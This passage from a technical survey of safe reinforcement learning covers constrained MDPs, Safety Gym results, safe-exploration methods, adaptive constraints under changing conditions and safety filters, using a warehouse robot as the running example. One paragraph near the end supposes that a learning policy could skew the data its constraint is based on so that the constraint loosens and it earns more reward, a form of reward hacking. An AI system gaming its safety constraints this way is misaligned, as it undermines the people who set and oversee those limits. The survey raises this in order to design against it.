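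*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that this approach works for problems with finitely many states. The agent estimates the cost of each action in each state and adds a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has tried that action in that state. It keeps to the known safe policy until that policy's estimated cost, including the margins, is less than halfway from its true cost to the limit. After that, it may use any policy whose estimated cost with margins is within the limit. With a probability that the designers choose, every policy it uses stays within the limit.

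The margins in the proof are extremely cautious. Suppose a problem has ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, the known safe policy has a cost 1 below the limit, and the permitted chance of any violation is 5 per cent. Under the proof's formula, the agent would follow the safe policy for about 130 million episodes before trying anything else, even if every episode went the same way. The warehouse robot works only 5,000 shifts in its life. Practical methods use much smaller margins, so this proof doesn't cover them.

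### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

For every action an agent could take, there is some conceivable world in which that action hurts somebody. Even standing still is dangerous if a robot starts in a forklift lane. Before its first action, the agent has no data to rule out any of these worlds, so its designers have to rule some of them out in advance.

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, study agents that must satisfy the constraint at every step. They assume that the agent starts with a known set of safe behaviour, because without one nothing could keep it out of unsafe states in the first episode. They also assume that the agent knows which states could follow each action, though not how likely each is. If the agent does not know that an action could lead to a dangerous state, it may take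 the action and end up there. If it wrongly believes that the best action could lead to a dangerous state, it may never try that action, and the reward it loses keeps growing for as long as it operates.

Agents with continuous states, such as positions and speeds, also need an assumption that similar situations have similar outcomes. Otherwise, braking tests in one aisle would be no evidence about the next. As and colleagues assume a known limit on how quickly outcomes can change with state and action, and Gaussian random disturbances. Their guarantee also requires that, with high probability, the plausible models include the true one throughout learning. If a patch of oil makes the brakes far weaker than in any of these models, all of them may predict that an action is safe when it is not.

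Prior knowledge of only part of the environment can be enough. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) assumes that designers have a model of just the features that determine the safety costs. For the warehouse, the model might include the positions and speeds of the robot and the people but leave out where parcels arrive and which bays have queues. The agent can use this partial model to find a conservative policy before it starts work. It then learns the rest from experience and moves to more rewarding policies without breaking the constraint. This suits cases where engineers understand the dangers better than they understand the task, but the agent's safety depends on the model including every feature that matters for safety.

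### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 because researchers had no standard way to compare how safely different algorithms learn. It is a set of simulated tasks that measure unsafe behaviour separately from reward. A simple wheeled or four-legged robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

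They proposed three measures: the reward of the final policy, whether that policy satisfies the constraint, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. The cost rate includes every unsafe step the agent took while learning.

The table shows the average results on 18 tasks. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms without constraints, and all figures are relative to PPO.

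| Algorithm | Final reward | Final violation | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Constrained policy optimisation earned much more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but it broke the constraint on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it, so by their rule it did worse. They attribute the violations to approximation errors, which seem to matter more on these harder tasks. Their version also left out the failure predictor that had compensated for such errors in the original experiments. They tuned each algorithm by hand and ran it only three times per task, so the exact figures are less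 reliable than the large gap in violations.

None of these algorithms learned safely in the strict sense. The limit allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, so a wheeled robot that met it exactly throughout its 10 million training steps would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues add that learners of this type, which build no model and don't store old experience, have to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

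The cost rate also has weaknesses. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a very long run can hide a bad start, and that a policy with wild swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that it doesn't show how unsafe steps cluster. They compare two simulated runs with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row. They argue that the longer stretch is more harmful and that the agent learns less from it about where the boundary lies, so they propose measuring the longest unbroken unsafe stretch as a share of the episode. This measure makes sense for a robot that strays into a forklift lane, but it matters less for collisions, where a single unsafe step can injure someone.

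### Recent methods

ActSafe, a method by As and colleagues, learns a model of the environment and estimates how uncertain the model is at each point. The agent first considers only the policies that look safe under every plausible model, and chooses the one that will take it through the situations where the model is most uncertain. Once this exploration has enlarged the set of policies that look safe, the agent looks for the one with the highest reward.

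The first tests used two simple simulated systems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with a type of model that matches the theory closely. ActSafe incurred no safety cost over ten episodes of exploration. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty did incur costs, which suggests that ActSafe's pessimism about that uncertainty kept its cost at zero. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the less cautious methods in the comparison.

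As and colleagues then tested a neural-network version that controlled robots in Safety Gym from camera images. Its violations were much smaller than those of the competing methods, but the agent had first collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. They explain that an untrained network cannot yet predict danger, and that designers could supervise this data collection. It would take about five and a half hours for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. A delivery robot could spend those hours in an empty building, but it would learn little about people there.

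Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid this phase by starting with a cautious policy from a simulator or from existing records. Their method, SOOPER, lets the agent try something new as long as it can still fall back on the cautious policy. Before each action $a_t$, it checks whether

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far in the episode. $\bar Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the new action and then follows the cautious policy. If the two add up to the budget $d$ or more, the cautious policy chooses the action instead. Suppose the robot has a budget of 10 close passes and has already had 6. Ignoring discounting, it may try a new route if the estimate for the rest of the episode is 3, but not if it is 5.

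The agent improves by practising in its learned model, where unsafe actions hurt nobody. A practice run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover whenever it can earn more by itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, so it doesn't need a separate exploration stage.

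In simulation, SOOPER met the constraint throughout learning on all five tasks in which the real dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. Wendl and colleagues also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to drive around tyres to a goal. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

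This is good evidence that an agent can learn on real hardware without breaking its constraint. But the constraint limits only expected discounted cost. The proof also assumes that the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are sound, while in practice Wendl and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. The car learned in separate episodes, with a reset after each. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to learn from one continuous run without resets, as a robot on the warehouse floor has to.

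### Pessimistic agents

All these methods need a cost function, so they protect only against harms that the designers listed. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids almost everything that has never happened before, so it also avoids harms nobody thought of.

The agent assigns a probability to each model in a possibly infinite list of world models, and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. At each step it selects models from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to more than a fraction $\beta$, such as 0.95. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. A larger $\beta$ includes more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

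Such an agent would rarely try anything, so it also has a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor whenever its worst-case value is zero.

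Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as the robot blocking a fire exit with a pallet. Cohen and Hutter prove that, over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The ratio $c_E$ is the initial probability of this second model divided by that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, both models predict the same observations, so data cannot change this ratio. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second model always stays among those the agent considers, so causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

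For example, if $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a lifetime risk of at most one in a thousand requires $1-\beta$ to be $10^{-8}$. This risk doesn't grow with the number of decisions, as it would if each decision carried a fixed risk. The guarantee fails only if the probability the agent assigns to the true model falls too far. The chance that this probability ever falls to a hundredth of its initial value is at most one in a hundred, however long the agent operates.

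The theorem requires the agent's list of world models to include the true world. The list must also contain every model up to a certain computational complexity, so that for any event simple enough to detect, it includes a world where that event ends all reward. Actual rewards must stay above some small positive amount. No computer could carry out the calculations with a list this general, so Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a guide for practical approximations.

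The mentor is a further weakness, since the theorem doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter show that, in the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of deferring falls to zero. But they give no bound on how long this takes, so a supervisor might have to help the robot for its entire ten years. The agent also can't tell whether something new is harmful or useful. If nobody has ever driven through a new loading door, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably let the mentor go first.

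### Requiring that the agent can always go back

Another way to avoid needing a list of harms is to forbid any action the agent can't undo. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that the usual ergodicity assumption fails for most physical machines, which would break before they had explored very much. They therefore restrict the agent to exploration policies that let it recover from wherever it goes. They tested the method by simulating a rover exploring Martian terrain, where it should not drive into a crater it can't climb out of.

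*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this requirement with an explicit safety constraint. A simulated rover starts from places known to be safe and learns which others are safe as it explores, while keeping a route back.

Ray and colleagues object that reversibility is a useful rule of thumb for some robots but irrelevant to many tasks, because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Under this rule, the warehouse robot could not do its job of loading parcels onto lorries that are about to leave.

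The rule can also permit harm, because whether an injury counts as irreversible depends on what the designers included in the state. If the state records where people are but not whether they are hurt, a robot can knock a packer over, wait for the packer to stand up, and return to the state it was in before.

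## Keeping the constraint valid when conditions change

Methods for safe exploration mostly assume that the agent's environment stays the same. When cardboard dust halves the warehouse robot's braking force, what it has learned about stopping distances is wrong. Researchers call this kind of change nonstationarity. Tomashevskiy's survey separates changes that come from outside, like the dust, from changes that the agent causes. For example, packers who have grown used to the robot may stop stepping out of its way.

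### Out of date or too late

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes two ways a fixed constraint can fail after deployment. One is that the constraint no longer describes what is safe. For example, the warehouse robot needs four metres to stop on the dusty floor, but its rule still requires only two. If it starts to brake when a person is two metres ahead, it obeys the rule but still hits them at 1.4 metres per second.

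The robot may also be unable to comply with a corrected constraint in time. Suppose the minimum distance changes to four metres as the robot drives onto the dust, with a person three metres ahead. The robot is already breaking the new rule, and even with full braking it hits the person at 1 metre per second. The new rule also doesn't help while the robot's policy still brakes as if the floor were clean, and the policy takes time to learn otherwise.

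The simplest response is to stay where conditions are familiar. The robot could avoid dusty aisles and keep its old constraint everywhere else. The survey calls this passive adaptation and notes that it can preserve even hard guarantees, but it stops working once the dust spreads to every aisle.

### Deriving the constraint from a fixed goal

Another response is to fix only the goal, such as never hitting anyone, and derive the specific constraint from current conditions. The warehouse robot can keep using the stopping-distance formula, $v^2/2b$, and update only its braking deceleration, $b$.

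In road traffic the danger also depends on how other drivers behave, and no simple formula covers that. Tomashevskiy's FC-Goal, short for Future Constraint Goals, learns the connection from data. It divides a car's operation into episodes and assumes that conditions, which it calls the context, change only between episodes. It works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, a neural network takes a short record of the car's actions and their results, and summarises the context as a list of typically 8 to 32 numbers.
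2. A second network uses the summaries of past episodes to forecast the context for at least the next ten, with an estimate of the uncertainty.
3. A third network predicts how much clearance the car will have over at least the next ten decisions.
4. A safety filter simulates several possible manoeuvres and rejects any that might leave too little clearance.

The uncertainty estimate in the second step may itself be wrong, so FC-Goal corrects it by a method called conformal calibration. For each recent episode, it measures how far the actual context $z$ was from the forecast $\mu$, relative to the predicted spread $\Sigma$:

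$$(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

It then finds a value that all but a fraction $\alpha$ of these scores fell below. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and 95 of the last 100 scores were below 12, the filter must allow for every context with a score up to 12.

Clearance is the distance to the nearest vehicle beyond what the car needs at its present speed:

$$\text{clearance} = \min_j\big(\text{distance to vehicle } j\big) - (d_0 + h\,v),$$

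where $d_0$ is a fixed gap and $h$ is a following time. With $d_0$ at half a metre and $h$ at one second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second with a person 3 metres away has a clearance of half a metre. The third network predicts a deliberately low value, which the true clearance should fall below only with a small probability $q$. The filter accepts a manoeuvre if this value is at least a margin $\epsilon$ at every step and in every context it has to allow for, though in practice it checks only a few extreme contexts. It picks the accepted manoeuvre that gives the best combination of progress and smoothness. If it accepts none, the car falls back on a cautious action such as braking in its lane.

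Tomashevskiy proves that the clearance then stays above the margin for the next $n$ decisions with probability at least

$$1-\alpha-nq.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $q = 0.01$ and $n = 10$, this is 85 per cent. For longer periods, the bound on the risk is the sum of the risks of successive blocks of $n$ decisions, so at ten decisions a second it passes 100 per cent after seven seconds. Keeping the warehouse robot's lifetime risk to one in a thousand this way would require $\alpha + nq$ to be below $7 \times 10^{-12}$, and no realistic amount of data could calibrate the networks that finely.

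The proof also assumes that the calibrated set contains the true context as often as intended, and FC-Goal assumes that contexts follow a pattern. A floor that gets dusty every Friday fits these assumptions, but the first dusty floor the robot encounters may not. The filter's formula also mismatches time scales, pairing the clearance $k$ decisions ahead with the context forecast $k$ episodes ahead, even though the context can't change within an episode.

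FC-Goal also simulates the car's movement with a simple model that ignores tyre grip. On the dusty floor, such a model would still predict normal braking, so the designers would have to make the modelled braking force depend on the context. In *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues infer hidden quantities such as friction during operation so that a safety filter can adapt to them.

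### What forecasting added in the driving tests

Tomashevskiy tested FC-Goal on a simulated car merging onto a highway. Traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise could change between episodes, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 50 per cent. Without safety measures, agents trained with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, had collision rates of about 5.5 per cent in constant conditions. When the probability of change was 50 per cent, the collision rates were 19.1 per cent for DQN and 16.6 per cent for PPO. With FC-Goal, both stayed below 1 per cent at every setting.

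Comparing the full method with versions that lack some of its parts is more useful. The table shows averages for the two algorithms when conditions had a 30 per cent chance of changing.

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint adapted to the present context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecasts without calibration | 2.03% | 10.51 |
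| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Adapting the constraint to current conditions cut collisions by more than half compared with a fixed constraint. Forecasting alone reduced them only slightly further, but allowing for forecast errors prevented about 90% of the remaining collisions.

The method also reduced collisions on road layouts that the agents had not trained on, from 6.18 to 0.49 per cent at an intersection and from 7.94 to 0.35 per cent on a racetrack. The paper reports a similar result for an ordinary highway, but those figures are identical to the averages for the merging task, so they may be a copying error. The main results come from only three training runs per setting.

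### Budgets and the speed of adaptation

LILAC+, the method in Tomashevskiy's paper on adaptive safety constraints, deals with late adaptation as well as outdated constraints. It too adjusts rules such as the minimum gap to the car in front according to present and forecast conditions. It then compares how fast the agent will need to adapt with how fast it can:

$$\rho_t = \frac{v^{\text{req}}_t}{v^{\text{cap}}_t}, \qquad v^{\text{req}}_t = \frac{\text{forecast change in context over the next } H \text{ steps}}{H}.$$

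The ratio $\rho_t$ is the forecast rate of change divided by the capacity $v^{\text{cap}}_t$ (plus a small constant, omitted here, that prevents division by zero). The capacity comes from the largest recent change after which the system returned to permitted behaviour without using its emergency fallback. Suppose dust is forecast to cut the robot's braking from 1 to 0.5 metres per second squared over the next ten minutes, a change of 0.05 a minute. If the fastest change it has recently coped with was 0.025 a minute, $\rho_t$ is 2. Any value above 1 means conditions may change faster than the agent can safely adapt, so LILAC+ tightens the constraints in advance.

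It also turns a budget for total cost into a limit on each action. If $B_t = d - \sum_{k<t} c_k$ is the remaining budget, the limit on the next cost is

$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R_t+\beta\max(0,\,\rho_t-1)}.$$

$N_t$ is the number of decisions left, or an estimate of how many risky situations are still to come. $R_t$ is the predicted level of risk, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the designers choose. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in FC-Goal.)

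Suppose the warehouse robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second. Each time it passes a person, the cost is its speed as a fraction of that top speed, and the budget for a shift is 30. By midday the robot has used 12, so 18 remains. If it expects to pass 60 more people, an equal share is 0.3 each, so it can pass them at 0.6 metres per second. Now suppose dust is on the way, with $\rho_t = 2$, $R_t = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. The second fraction is then $1/2.5 = 0.4$, so the limit falls to $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, or 0.24 metres per second.

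As long as $N_t$ is at least 1, no action can use more than what remains of the budget, so the total never exceeds it. This holds even if the forecast is wrong, because the risk and speed terms can only lower the limit. But the robot must always have an action that uses less than the limit, and the amount each action uses must be known in advance.

Dividing the budget equally also works badly for costs that come in whole numbers. If the robot may make ten close passes in a shift of 288,000 decisions, and $N_t$ counts decisions, the limit starts at about 0.00003. A close pass costs 1, so the robot may not make any until the last ten decisions of the shift. Designers can avoid this by counting encounters instead or by grading the cost, as in the example above.

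Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on the same merging task under strongly changing conditions, with 30 runs for each method. The unconstrained agent averaged 165 violations, an agent with fixed constraints averaged 4.76, and LILAC+ averaged 1.55. Fixed constraints prevented 97 per cent of the violations, and LILAC+ prevented about two thirds of the rest but earned 8 per cent less reward than the agent with fixed constraints. LILAC+ received the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the test doesn't measure how well it would work if it had to infer them.

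*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a related filter that divides the remaining budget by the number of decisions left, then tightens the resulting limit when traffic is dense or changing quickly. Across four road layouts, the filter cut the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. The paper does not compare it with a fixed constraint, and a few of the collision rates are identical to figures in a separate table on closeness to other cars.

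*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) extends the comparison of speeds by estimating the agent's capacity to adjust from changes during training after which violations fell back below a target rate within a set time. It also cites evidence that neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn over time, so an estimate made in a robot's first year may be too high for its tenth.

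In the experiment, the agent broke the safety rules in 6.9 per cent of the 1,000 decisions after a change of conditions. Penalising risky actions during learning and filtering them during operation reduced this to 4.4 per cent. The filter alone reduced it to 5.1 per cent, but did better than the combination on the worst stretch of the run. However, conditions had a 50 per cent chance of changing at each decision, so each period of 1,000 decisions included about 500 further changes. The figures therefore don't measure how quickly the agent recovers from a single change.

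One researcher developed all four methods and tested them in the same driving simulator. Their guarantees hold only if the forecasts or risk estimates are accurate enough and a safe action is always available.

### Forgetting how to be safe

Adapting to new conditions can also damage behaviour that was already safe. A neural network uses the same weights for everything it does, so training it for the dusty floor can change how it behaves on the clean one. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier learned behaviour catastrophic forgetting. Coursey and colleagues' definition of safe continual learning requires a policy to stay safe in conditions it has already met, and they tested whether existing methods achieve this.

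The experimenters used three simulated robots. A two-legged runner had to move as fast as it could without exceeding 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, the experimenters removed or repaired one of its legs. A four-legged robot had a similar task and lost its front or back legs. A robot arm had to turn off a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug that stood in the way. It practised each task for two million steps and then repeated the sequence. The speed limits and the rule about the mug never changed.

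Coursey and colleagues compared eight methods. One was PPO, with no protection against either harm or forgetting. Three were safe-learning methods: constrained policy optimisation, an ordinary Lagrangian method and the Lagrangian method with a control-engineering correction. Two others were designed to prevent forgetting. Experience replay mixes old data with new, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. EWC minimises

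$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the training loss for the new task, $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after an earlier task, and $F_i$ measures how strongly that weight affected the policy's choices.

The paper introduces the last two methods. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward and then applies EWC. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged but gives less protection to weights that mattered in costly situations, so that the agent can unlearn unsafe behaviour.

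The table gives averages over five training runs. "Forgetting" is the reward lost on returning to an earlier task, as a share of what the agent had gained by learning it.

| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: forgetting | Runner: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
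| Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| Lagrangian with correction | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | ran out of memory | ran out of memory |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on the runner, with little forgetting, and on the four-legged robot, at 312 against 801 for the next best method. But on the arm it completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, and rarely reaching the button gave it fewer chances to knock over the mug. Cost-Fisher EWC was about as unsafe as PPO, so letting an agent forget unsafe behaviour was not enough to make it safe.

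The forgetting column measures lost reward, so it doesn't show whether the agents forgot how to be safe. The arm's costs around each change of task do give evidence of this. When the agent trained with constrained policy optimisation moved from the tap to the button, its costs jumped, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when it later returned to the button. The first jump could be inexperience with the new task, but the second looks like forgetting, because the agent had already practised that task for two million steps.

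The experimenters made the tests easier by telling the agents when the task changed. Coursey and colleagues also point out that an agent that must never break a constraint must never forget it, but they leave open how to achieve this.

Designers can avoid some of this risk by keeping the safety rule outside the network that learns the task. If the stopping-distance formula is in a separate program, training the network for a dusty floor can't erase it.

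### What theory can promise about a changing world

When conditions change, there may be no single best policy to compare an agent with. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes dynamic regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with one that always uses the best policy for the present moment. Bounds on dynamic regret depend on a variation budget, the sum of the differences between successive versions of the environment. A floor that changes every day adds far more to this sum than one that gets dusty once in ten years.

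Ding and Lavaei, and later Wei and colleagues, extended this approach to CMDPs whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities all change. According to Tomashevskiy's survey, both groups' algorithms adapt by restarting at intervals. Ding and Lavaei assume that designers know certain limits on the variation in advance, while Wei and colleagues do not. Both limit cost only on average. Restarting deliberately discards earlier learning, so it works better for a robot whose old conditions never return than for one that sees the same crowds every December.

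There is a limit to what any such algorithm can achieve. Gatti (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, studies a simpler problem in which the agent makes the same choice again and again and there are no states. If both rewards and constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that lost reward and total violation both grow more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. Gatti's algorithms instead keep total violation to roughly

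$$\sqrt{T} + C,$$

where $C$ measures how much the constraints change and safe rounds don't cancel unsafe ones. If the constraints eventually settle down, violations become rare. If they keep changing at a steady rate, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound permits violations at a steady rate for as long as the agent operates.

Meta-learning tries to make adaptation faster by having the agent practise on many related tasks and learn a starting policy that it can adjust to a new task. For the warehouse robot, the tasks could be floors with different amounts of grip. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves bounds on constraint violations that are tighter when the tasks are similar. These bounds limit only the average violation over all the tasks, so the robot could still violate the constraint badly on one floor.

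*Safe meta-RL* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) sets a stricter requirement. The starting policy must meet the constraint, within a small tolerance, on every task the agent might face, and every policy the agent uses while adapting must also be safe. The robot would start cautiously enough for the dustiest floor and speed up as it learned that the floor was cleaner. But the constraint limits only expected cost. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) similarly guarantees that, with high probability, the agent explores a new task safely. The amount of data this agent needs depends on how varied the tasks are.

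Yuan, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*, mask individual actions of the learned policy so that the probability of unsafe ones is very small. They tested the mask on four standard simulated tasks. According to Tomashevskiy's survey, it blocks actions that lead to states one step away from a known unsafe set. One step is far too few for the warehouse robot, which needs twenty decisions to stop from full speed. Its designers would have to include every unrecoverable state in the unsafe set, and more states become unrecoverable when the floor gets dusty. Tomashevskiy objects that nobody can expect to know the unsafe states of all future tasks.

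### Who should be able to change the constraint

The case for fixed constraints is stronger than the driving results suggest. Designers who expect dust can require four clear metres ahead at 2 metres per second from the start. With only two clear metres, the robot would be limited to 1.4 metres per second instead of 2, even on a clean floor, and a company might well accept that. Inspectors can also read a fixed rule and test the robot against it. But the rule covers only the conditions the designers thought of. If oil cuts the braking force to a tenth, the robot needs 20 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and a rule strict enough for oil would limit it to 0.6 metres per second with two clear metres ahead.

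An adaptive constraint can cover more conditions without slowing the robot all the time, but a wrong forecast can loosen it. Suppose cleaners usually sweep the warehouse on Sunday night, so the system forecasts a clean floor on Monday and returns to the two-metre rule. If the cleaners didn't come, the robot is less safe than under a fixed four-metre rule.

The agent can also affect the evidence. A policy that happens to brake only on clean patches would make the floor look safer, which would loosen the constraint and let the robot make more deliveries and earn more reward. Training could then reinforce this behaviour, a form of reward hacking. FC-Goal trains its context network to predict what happens next, not to earn reward. This reduces the problem, but the car's behaviour still determines what data the network gets.

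It would therefore be sensible to let forecasts tighten a constraint but not loosen it, as in the LILAC+ budget formula. The warehouse robot could test its brakes every morning in an empty aisle and calculate its stopping distance from the lower of the measured and forecast braking forces. If the forecast wrongly predicted dust, the robot would make fewer deliveries, but if it wrongly predicted a clean floor, the robot would still use the lower measured force.

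The survey classifies constraints by whether the cost function, the threshold or both can change. A long-lived robot probably needs different rules for changing different parts of its constraint. Striking a person should count as failure under all conditions, and no automatic process should be able to change that or raise its budget. Measured quantities such as braking force have to update automatically, because no person can track them from minute to minute. Only engineers should change the formula that turns these measurements into a distance, and they should test each change first. If false alarms have made the robot too slow, someone responsible for safety, not for the number of deliveries, should decide whether to relax its limits.

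A tighter constraint isn't always safer. The survey's car with a 40-mile-per-hour limit is too slow for a fast highway, and a forklift may hit a robot that stops in its lane. Emergency braking also depends on the floor. If the robot reaches the dust at full speed with a person three metres ahead, tightening the constraint can't prevent the collision, so the robot has to slow down before it drives onto a floor it hasn't tested.

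## Safety enforced by a separate filter or monitor

When designers keep the warehouse robot's stopping-distance rule in a separate program, that program can act as a safety filter, which checks every action the policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. The filter works the same way with an untrained policy as with a finished one. (Developers of language models similarly use separate classifiers to block harmful outputs.)

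A filter has to keep the robot inside an invariant safe set, because outside such a set, replacing the robot's action may come too late to keep it safe. Filters differ mainly in how their designers describe that set.

### Shields built from logical rules

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a filter called a shield, which a computer constructs from rules in temporal logic. This is a formal language for statements about time, in which $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step". For example, the rule that the robot must brake as soon as someone has pressed its stop button is

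$$G(\text{pressed} \rightarrow X\,\text{braking}).$$

The main example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while a valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save heating energy, though nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level.

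To build the shield, a program treats the problem as a game between one player who sets the flows, within the stated limits, and another who controls the valve. The program finds which of the game's 602 states allow the valve player to obey the rules forever, much as the elimination procedure finds an invariant safe set. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because up to 6 more litres could flow in before the valve may close again. Below 4 litres, it keeps the valve open.

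A shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe action afterwards. Replacement has the advantage of working with a policy that is already trained and was never designed for a shield.

The program that builds the shield needs the limits on the flows but not their probabilities, and it can ignore anything that doesn't affect the rules. But the limits have to be right. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve when the tank holds 93 litres could add 9 litres and make it overflow.

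### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, engineers often describe the safe set with a function $h(s)$ that is at least zero inside the set and negative outside it. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the machine has some action for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The filter permits only actions that satisfy this inequality. When $h$ is large, it may fall quickly. As $h$ approaches zero it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the machine never leaves the safe set.

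For the warehouse robot, $h$ can be the distance that would be left over after full braking, $d - v^2/2b$. With $b = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and a person standing straight ahead, the inequality becomes

$$\text{acceleration} \le \frac{h}{v} - 1.$$

At full speed and 4 metres from the person, the robot may keep its speed but not increase it. At 3 metres it must brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or more, and at 2 metres it must brake fully. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. If the policy proposes speeding up at 3 metres, the robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. A filter that only checked whether the next state was safe would let the robot continue at full speed almost to the 2-metre point, then make it brake hard.

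Many robots act at fixed intervals, and the usual condition for them is $h(s_{t+1}) \ge \rho\,h(s_t)$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If $\rho = 0.9$, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth at each decision. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove in *CBF-RL* that the continuous version is still a good approximation if the intervals are short enough, typically a hundredth of a second or less. The warehouse robot's intervals are ten times longer, so its designers should use the discrete version.

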